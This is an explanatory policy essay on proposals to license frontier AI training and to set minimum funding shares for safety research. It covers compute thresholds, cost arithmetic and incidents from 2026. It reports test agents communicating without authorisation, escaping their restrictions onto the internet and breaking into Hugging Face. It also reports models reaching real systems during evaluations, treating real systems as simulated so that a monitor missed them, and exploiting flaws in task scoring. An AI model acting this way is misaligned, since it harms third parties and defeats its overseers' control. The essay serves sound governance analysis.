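# Licences to Train Frontier AI Models and Funding Shares for AI Safety Research

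## What the two proposals ask for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at least about as capable as the best existing ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce these models through training runs, which are enormous computations on thousands of specialised chips. Since 2023, researchers and politicians have put forward two proposals, often together. One would require a government licence to train the most capable models. The other would require companies and governments to spend a minimum share of their AI research and development money, often one third, on safety research, which aims to make AI systems controllable, secure and unlikely to cause serious harm.

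Both ideas entered public debate in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended licensing to a Senate subcommittee. In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), asked for a one-third funding share for safety research and for governments to be ready to license development. The ideas came back in 2026, after more than 1,200 laboratory employees asked Washington to help build tools for slowing AI down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and the United States government began approving individual model releases without a licensing law. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major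 factor in their vote.

### From plan to release

Before training a frontier model, a developer plans how many chips, how much data and how much time the run will need, and then obtains the hardware. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divides this process into hardware, training and deployment, and notes that many developers rent their chips from cloud companies or work with partners such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. A government can therefore regulate two parties before training begins, the developer and the owner of the data centre. A compute licence is permission to operate a site large enough for frontier training, and a training licence is permission to begin a covered run.

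A model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, start as random numbers. During training, the model processes huge quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The finished weights are valuable because anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. The report also says that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computation when the model is used. A law about training therefore has to state whether it covers the later rounds. During training, a regulator could require tests at set intervals and protection against theft of the weights.

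Employees and hired testers then use the model inside the company. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, observe that this blurs the line between development and deployment. Developers never release some models to the public, because they use them to produce intellectual property that they sell in another form. At this stage a government can require capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially its dangerous abilities, and can require outsiders to run some of them.

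At release, the developer either offers the model through a service it controls or publishes the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download. Unlike a service, published weights cannot be withdrawn. A model's abilities can also change after release, as customers retrain it on their own data or connect it to search engines and other tools. Customers sometimes discover skills that the developer missed, too. Duties to monitor use and report incidents apply at this stage, as do orders to suspend a model.

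Smith illustrates the stages with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model there and a third to release it. A single licence could instead precede all development and carry conditions that last through release. Alternatively, the law could require a licence only for release, with conditions on how the developer had trained and secured the model. Training a model without meeting those conditions would then be lawful, but the developer could not sell it.

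### A ladder of obligations

Most of the duties that legislators and researchers have suggested for AI developers are much lighter than licensing, although public discussion often uses that word for any duty. A useful test for telling them apart is whether the developer may go ahead if the government receives the paperwork and does nothing.

| Obligation | What the developer must do | If the government does not react |
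|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give the regulator its name and the systems it is building | Work continues |
| Notification | Announce a planned training run | The run starts on time |
| Published safety plan | Publish how it will test for dangers and limit them | Work continues |
| Outside audit | Admit independent examiners | Work continues |
| Release approval | Obtain permission before offering a finished model to users | Training and internal use continue; release is illegal |
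| Training licence | Obtain permission before starting a covered run | Starting the run is illegal |
| Prohibition | Refrain from the activity | There is nothing to apply for |

Bengio and colleagues wanted frontier systems to be registered while still in development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require developers to give notice of planned training runs. As models become more dangerous, developers would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for the regulator's approval. Registration, notification and safety cases can thus be steps towards a licence, although a legislature need not go further.

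Some companies already publish safety plans without a law requiring them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve that issued or updated one in 2025. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require the largest developers to publish such plans and undergo outside audits. Under the draft, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours. The developer could pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

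The same draft contains a power to block models, which is easily mistaken for a licence. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators have also sought a blocking power. Under such a power, a model goes ahead unless the government acts in time and, in Anthropic's version, persuades a court.

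Medicine already uses release approval, where a company may sell a new drug only after it has passed the required tests. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, comes close to requiring this for AI. In the copy at Congress.wiki, the bill bars anyone from deploying an advanced AI system before meeting the duties to the government that the bill sets, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains both of the top two rungs, a training licence and a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 3 September 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue credentials for work on "advanced" AI and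 could adjust the threshold for "advanced" as the technology changes. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with no permit available. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

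A licence is the only one of these duties that makes an activity unlawful until permission is given, and release approval is in effect a licence for release. A developer that forgets to send a required notification has broken a reporting rule, but its training was still legal. Under a training licence, starting without permission is itself the offence, however careful the developer was. Anderljung and colleagues note that a licence works before the activity begins, whereas ordinary enforcement penalises a breach afterwards. A licence also shifts to the developer the burden of producing evidence and the cost of regulatory delay, because its chips sit idle during the review.

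Permission before development is rarer than permission before sale, but it exists. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its builder may test it. A legislature can also require separate permissions for different stages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an aircraft in one procedure and the manufacture of copies in another. An AI law would have to decide whether to divide permission in a similar way, and whether to license the company, as banking law does, or each training run.

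### The funding share as a fraction

The second proposal is at bottom a piece of arithmetic. If S is spending on safety research and C is all other AI research and development spending, the funding share is

S / (S + C).

A share of one third means spending one dollar on safety research for every two dollars spent on everything else (S = C/2). The rule can't be applied until the law defines which spending counts as safety research, what total the share is taken from, and who must pay.

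The numerator depends on what counts as safety research. Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of budgets for "safety and ethical use", which is broader than the definition above. Some work is also both safety and capability research. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that certain safety measures may advance capabilities, or need advanced capabilities to work. To address this problem, *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes counting research towards the minimum only if the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that counted capability research as safety research would then have to reveal it to its competitors.

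The share that goes to safety can be several times larger or smaller depending on what it is a share of. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes a hypothetical laboratory that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research receives 5% of all computing power but 9% of the computing power used for research. The AI Futures Project suggests a safety minimum of 25% of all computing power, with 70% reserved for outside customers. Although 25% is less than one third, this split leaves only 5% for capability research, so safety would receive 25 of every 30 units used for research, or 83%. Research budgets also include salaries and data, so requiring a percentage of computing power is different from requiring the same percentage of money.

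Last, a law has to specify who pays. It could apply to each company's own budget, apply to the government's research budget, or require companies to pay a levy into a common fund. Within a company, the effect on the speed of AI development depends on where the resources for safety come from. Suppose Gan's laboratory must raise safety to one third of its research computing power. If the extra computing power comes from serving customers, safety rises from 5 units to 25, capability research keeps its 50, and new abilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, safety rises only to about 18 units and capability research falls to about 37. Progress at a given level of capability would then be about 14% slower, on Gan's assumption that research speed follows the square root of computing power.

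### The economic premise behind both

Supporters of both proposals start from the claim that developers, left to themselves, will spend too little on safety. Part of the reason is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Bengio and colleagues compare AI developers to manufacturers that cut costs by releasing waste into rivers. For example, a precaution might cost $3 billion and lower the chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage by one percentage point. It would prevent $10 billion of damage on average. But if the developer would bear only $100 billion of the accident's damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the precaution would save it only $1 billion on average, and a company that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

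Competition can make this worse, since a developer that pauses to test may lose the market to one that does not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety under competition as a familiar mechanism in economics. But in the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it proves unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's spending on safety. This argument is sound, but it covers only harm to paying customers. A hospital that criminals attack with the help of a model may have no contract with the developer and no way to reward it for being careful.

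The other part of the premise concerns knowledge. Published safety research is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily be kept from using it. If a new method for detecting deception in models costs $30 million to find and is worth $20 million to each of five developers, it is worth $100 million in all, but no developer gains by paying for it alone, so each does better to wait for another to publish. Blomquist and colleagues expect this free-riding among countries as well as companies. The argument is weaker where a developer can keep its findings secret and have the advantage to itself, but its rivals' models then stay less safe than they could be.

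A licence addresses the externality by forbidding the developer to impose the risk until it has shown that the risk is acceptably low. A funding share addresses the shortage of shared knowledge. Neither is a good substitute for the other, and a theoretical result suggests why some people want both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, one stable outcome is that both race at full speed. In this model, more safety research is not enough by itself to make rivals slow down. A slower pace becomes easier to sustain if the companies bear some of the losses that a disaster would impose on society. This is an argument for some legal constraint on developers, though liability for damage might work as well as a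 licence.

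## Why require permission before training

A law that constrains developers must specify when the constraint begins. Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued in detail that it should begin well before release. They reasoned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that nobody can guarantee a released model will stay harmless, and that models spread quickly once someone steals or publishes them.

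### The three premises

Developers can forecast a model's overall performance because its average error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as they add data and computation, but individual skills are harder to forecast. As language models grew, researchers saw them improve abruptly at unscrambling words, at a type of arithmetic and at answering questions in Persian. Other researchers dispute that these jumps are real, as the paper acknowledges. Even without such jumps, developers could still miss some skills, because a general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than they can test. Users discovered, for instance, that some models solved more problems when asked to reason step by step. A developer can therefore sell a model without knowing everything it can do.

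Safe deployment is difficult partly because nobody can build a safeguard against an ability that nobody has noticed. Known dangers are also hard to contain. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals.

Frontier AI capabilities can spread beyond the company that first develops them. Training a frontier model is very expensive but running one is cheap, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Competitors can also catch up by building their own models. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind appears to have built a stronger model.

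Together, the premises imply that a company could easily release a model with a dangerous ability it has missed, and that no regulator could recall the copies once they circulate. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation should cover development, release and the period afterwards. They are more cautious about licensing, which they would reserve for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests large-scale harm is possible and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive.

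The first two premises mainly support testing a finished model before the public gets it, which requiring approval for release would achieve. The case for requiring permission before training depends on a further premise, that serious harm can occur while the model is still inside the company.

### What can go wrong before release

One such harm is theft. Weights are worth stealing before a model goes on sale, and Smith points out that a rival country could promptly steal a model trained in a poorly secured data centre. By the time the developer applied for release approval, the thief would have a copy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The theft argument is still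 mostly a forecast, though, and none of the 2026 incidents below involved an outsider stealing weights.

A regulator that approved only releases would have no occasion to examine an unreleased model, however its developer used it internally. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company has no plans to release it.

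Small-scale testing also brings outsiders into contact with models. Anderljung and colleagues mention crowdworkers, people whom companies pay to try out a model and rate its answers. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its filters against biological weapons on its contractors' 133 million conversations with its models. A very large number of conversations can therefore take place under weaker protections than the public version has, although the episode doesn't show that any contractor sought help with biological weapons.

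### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software, often for hours without human help. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running an internal research model did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

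The trouble began during training, when an agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. An internal team saw signs of both events in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of those signs. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

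OpenAI's first statement, in July, referred to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. Its August account described the main model as a research model the company never intended to release. The distinction matters legally because a developer must eventually seek approval for a model only if it wants to sell it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. In one case, malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs and four models.

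Two of those models were an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, a copy saved partway through development, and an internal research model. The others were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic has made available to customers or selected partners. All seven runs were part of Anthropic's regular pre-release evaluations, and all lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of its released models. An outside company had built the test environments, which were supposed to have no internet connection but had one by mistake.

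The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the model was meant to have internet access.

### Which rule would have prevented them

Besides release approval and a training licence, a legislature could adopt a containment rule, which would require developers to isolate and monitor powerful models during training and testing, whether or not they planned to release them. The United States already regulates dangerous germs and toxins in roughly this way. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold them must register, follow handling rules and admit inspectors, even if they don't sell anything.

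| Incident | Release approval | Containment rule | Training licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | No, because the main model was not meant for release | Probably, if it required live monitoring and a halt after the first escape | Only if it carried the same conditions |
| Four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations | No, because the harm occurred in tests that precede release | Yes, by requiring a check of the internet connection | Only if its conditions also bound outside testers |
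| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | No, and a regulator might itself order such a test | Perhaps, through limits on the model's actions and live monitoring | Unlikely, because a government body ran the test |

Release approval works badly here, and the same problem would arise in future cases. To approve a release, a regulator needs to know what a model can do at its most dangerous, so testers reduce the safeguards and have the model attempt difficult attacks. Stricter approval rules could therefore lead to more tests of the kind that went wrong, which is a reason to combine release approval with a containment rule.

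A fairly simple containment rule could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, since the company believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A regulator who inspected OpenAI's plans beforehand would probably have approved them, because the company had tested its isolated environment and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A legal duty to stop and report when a model first reached the internet without permission could have applied in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it would have worked only if the staff who saw the warning signs had passed them on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)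 reported that the company had missed several such signs.

A training licence with no containment conditions would have done little to prevent the incidents. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so an official looking mainly for unusually large training runs would have had no obvious reason to refuse a licence. The incidents are therefore strong evidence for legal duties that start before release, but weaker evidence for requiring permission, since regulators could enforce a containment rule through inspections and fines. Requiring permission would add an inspection before training starts and let regulators stop a careless developer from starting.

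### Judging a model that does not yet exist

An opponent of training licences can object that the regulator would have nothing to inspect before training. Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this in an appendix, where they write that no rigorous method can reliably determine in advance whether a model will have dangerous abilities. Their first premise adds to the difficulty, because the more unexpected the abilities are, the less a regulator can learn from a training plan. An official who had to decide on the plan alone might approve everything, which would make the licence a formality, or refuse harmless projects out of caution.

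Staged licences are the usual reply. Before the training run, the regulator would judge only what it could examine then, such as the developer's security, its containment arrangements and the results of smaller trial models. During training, the developer would save checkpoints and test them at regular intervals, as Smith suggests, and could continue only if the results were satisfactory. Release would be a separate decision. The bill by Sanders and Casar, for example, requires approval to deploy a model in addition to the training licence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

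Developers can interrupt training and go back to an earlier version of a model, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to exploit flaws in the scoring of its tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. A review during training could also have found a problem at OpenAI. The company later analysed a run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased as training went on.

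These reviews are only as reliable as the tests they use. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in its four incidents. When it later tried a new monitoring program on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the program missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the real systems as simulated. Staged review answers the objection that there is nothing to inspect, but a regulator who relied on similar tools could still have wrongly but confidently approved the next stage.

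Alternatively, a regulator could license the company, since it can judge a company's record and management without predicting what a particular model will do. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, modelled on those for national banks, with separate approval required before high-risk systems are released. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter would not by itself reveal a dangerous training run at a well-managed company.

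### Harm that depends on use

Opponents also argue that the law should regulate how people use models, because the same ability can be useful or harmful. A model that writes persuasive text can help a company write its newsletter or a propagandist run a campaign, and nobody can tell during training which it will be. Anderljung and colleagues accept this point and add that the danger of an ability depends on what people could already do without the model and on how well society can defend itself. A licensing official would have to guess at all this months in advance.

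The objection is convincing for ordinary misuse. Laws against fraud or hacking punish the person who does the harm without restricting other users. They work less well against a foreign government that has stolen the weights. They would also have been little help in July 2026, when the developer's own test caused the harm, rather than misuse by a customer.

But the OpenAI incident also partly supports the objection. When the company later repeated this type of evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The danger depended heavily on how the company used the models. Rules about internal use would address that directly, and they could also cover models trained before any licensing law took effect.

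### Liability, transparency and audits

Even if the law should act before release, a licence may be needlessly expensive. Liability requires no advance approval, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The company also usually knows its own systems better than an official does. The Senate draft that Stan described includes a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

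Liability works only if the victim knows whom to sue. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and found out five days later when OpenAI came forward. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two it had reached had noticed nothing. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance. Liability is therefore a reasonable response to accidents as small as those of 2026, if developers have to report them, but a poor response to a catastrophe.

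The evidence for transparency rules is stronger. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. Anthropic began its review two days later and had identified three incidents by 24 July. OpenAI's disclosure had led a competitor to look for similar failures, and no regulator had to approve anything. Crowell & Moring reports that members of both parties in Congress support bills that would require developers to have a framework for managing risks.

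Voluntary disclosure also left long gaps. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that the April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have detected it. The January incident did not emerge until August. Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation, given in July, which described the events as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Its later assessment found that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

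Outside audits could correct such errors sooner. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. The compulsory audits in Anthropic's draft bill build on an existing framework. According to Baker Botts, that framework covers only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Smaller companies would avoid the cost, and the large ones could keep training during the audits.

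Companies can also pause training without being ordered to. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and that Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks. Supporters of licensing can answer that both pauses came after the damage, and that each company chose what to pause and when to resume. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry.

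As a rough estimate, a 30-day review before training would cost a developer $144 million if it left 100,000 chips, reserved at $2 an hour each, idle. Using the chips for other work would reduce that cost, and lost sales would increase it. If the training run could cause an accident that did $100 billion of damage, the review would cover the $144 million by lowering the risk of that accident by about 0.14 percentage points, or one chance in 700.

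That is a small reduction, which is why supporters of licensing consider the delay cheap. But a licence would have to achieve it on top of what containment rules and audits would achieve without stopping the run. If those measures lowered the risk by one percentage point and a licence lowered it by 1.05 points, the extra 0.05 points would be worth $50 million, about a third of the cost of the delay. The incidents of 2026 don't show which figures are realistic. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents that the leading laboratories have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

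## Which training runs would need a licence

The burden of a licensing system depends largely on how many training runs have to wait for permission. Most proposals decide which runs must do so with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and a run's size is the total number its chips perform from start to finish.

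### Counting operations

Regulators like this measure mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation is

C = 6ND,

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs

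6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

This run would be above a threshold of 10^25 and just below one of 10^26.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. The example run would therefore occupy 40,000 such chips for about 12 weeks, and longer in practice, because chips rarely reach that speed. At the 2024 prices in the same paper, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so this run would cost about $63 million before salaries and earlier experiments. Few organisations can pay that much, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. Outsiders can also check how much computing a run used, since a cloud company knows a customer's total without seeing the customer's data or designs.

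Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations of training compute, but none of the rules below requires a licence to train. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Congress bill that lapsed, came closest. It would have let an official prohibit a model's release after a review of up to 90 days.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Main duties above it |
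|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government of planned training; report security measures and test results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission; test the model, limit serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26, if the computation also cost at least $100 million | Submit a safety plan; take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes |
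| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024, lapsed) | 10^26 | Run a government-designed test before release and accept a possible ban |

Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. A training licence is stricter than anything in the table, so by this reasoning its threshold should be at least 10^26.

### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. Matching a model that once took 10^26 operations to train, and so needed a licence, would then take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

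The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. The effect of a 10^26 threshold depends heavily on which rate is right.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed for the same ability after three years | Time until that ability needs only 10^25 |
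|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

In the last row, a single A100 chip could do the work in two and a half weeks. *The Closing Window* concludes that regulating by computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But a gain of 60 times a year may well not last for three years, and there is little evidence for any particular rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that used similar amounts of training computation and found that their estimated capability had risen by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, a sixteenfold spread.

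The yearly averages may also overstate how much developers with small budgets gain from algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more at larger scale. If this is right, small developers will take longer than the table implies to reproduce a licensed model.

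The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. At that growth rate, the largest runs would use 25 times as much computation two years later, and a company well behind the leaders could exceed that threshold with a model that nobody considered exceptional. A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary large models while still missing dangerous small ones.

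It is hard to say whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold over time. As training becomes more efficient, the regulator would have to lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities. But Heim and Koessler also cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If efficiency also triples each year, an ability that takes $70 million of computation to train today would take about $1 million in three years. If the threshold fell far enough to keep covering that ability, start-ups and university departments would need licences. Heim and Koessler add that a regulator might raise the threshold if models just above it proved harmless, or if society became better at defending itself against them.

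### Computation outside the main run

The formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually used about 1% as much computation and many customers repeat them. The argument from computation soon weakened, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports estimates that the later stages had come to use 10 to 20% of the total. If the 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the example were only 80% of the computation, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26, and the developer would need a licence under a 10^26 threshold that counted every stage.

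A model can also improve without further training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem before answering and did better on many tasks when it had more computation for this. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini, a much smaller version released at the same time, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation during use could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of the extra computation if given 100,000 times the usual amount. Adding this computation to the legal total would be awkward because it depends on what each user does with the model. The paper suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and applying a lower one to some other systems.

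Developers could also stay below a threshold through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces examples and a smaller "student" is trained on them. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below both common thresholds, even if its teacher had needed a licence. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this might not work in the EU, where regulators can also classify a model by its performance. A licensing law could count the teacher's computation towards the student's total, but then even a small model for a phone might need a licence.

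Developers can also split a training run between them. If one company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and publishes the weights, and another uses the same amount to improve it, the final model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, although neither company has crossed 10^26. The law could count all the computation behind the final weights, whoever did it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that anyone could always trace this computation, because developers share models at several stages and can train them on machines in many places with many owners.

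The definition also has to cover unusual cases. Some models send each token through only a few of their internal sections, called experts. If a 500-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the example run would perform 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 9 × 10^25, and would fall below the EU's threshold. Hooker recommends counting all the experts, because the model's performance depends on all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation used to create artificial training data, or count a stretch of training twice if it fails and has to be repeated. Any answer to these questions gives some company a reason to rearrange its work.

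Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another incentive to use less computation. Heim and Koessler reply that, with a given method, a developer who uses less computation gets a weaker model. They regard better methods as normal progress rather than evasion. Their distinction is fair, but the resulting model is just as capable whether the better method counts as progress or evasion.

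### A first filter or a measure of risk

Hooker's basic objection is that no government has justified its threshold. Neither the American order nor the EU law explained why danger should begin at 10^26 or 10^25 operations. She doubts that anyone could yet justify an exact figure, because a model's particular skills are so hard to predict. The amount of computation also doesn't reflect precautions. Two models trained with equal computation fall on the same side of the threshold even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

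She also shows how quickly small models have improved. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion. These comparisons support the case that fixed thresholds become outdated, but they are weaker evidence about computation than they seem, because the number of parameters is only one factor in the formula. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes more computation than training a 180-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens.

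Heim and Koessler agree with much of the criticism. They say that models trained with more computation tend to have lower average error, that models with lower error tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose more risk. Because each of these relationships is only rough, they call computation a "very crude proxy" for danger. They still defend a computation threshold as a first filter to pick out the few models worth examining. Test results for those models would then determine which precautions the developer must take. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which finding a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller study of the site. They found no other measure that a regulator could obtain as early and as cheaply.

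Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argues that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. The small reasoning models that followed weaken this argument without refuting it. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, but it came out some months after o1 had shown what such a model could do. A compute threshold is probably better at finding the first model with a dangerous ability than at finding the smaller ones that follow.

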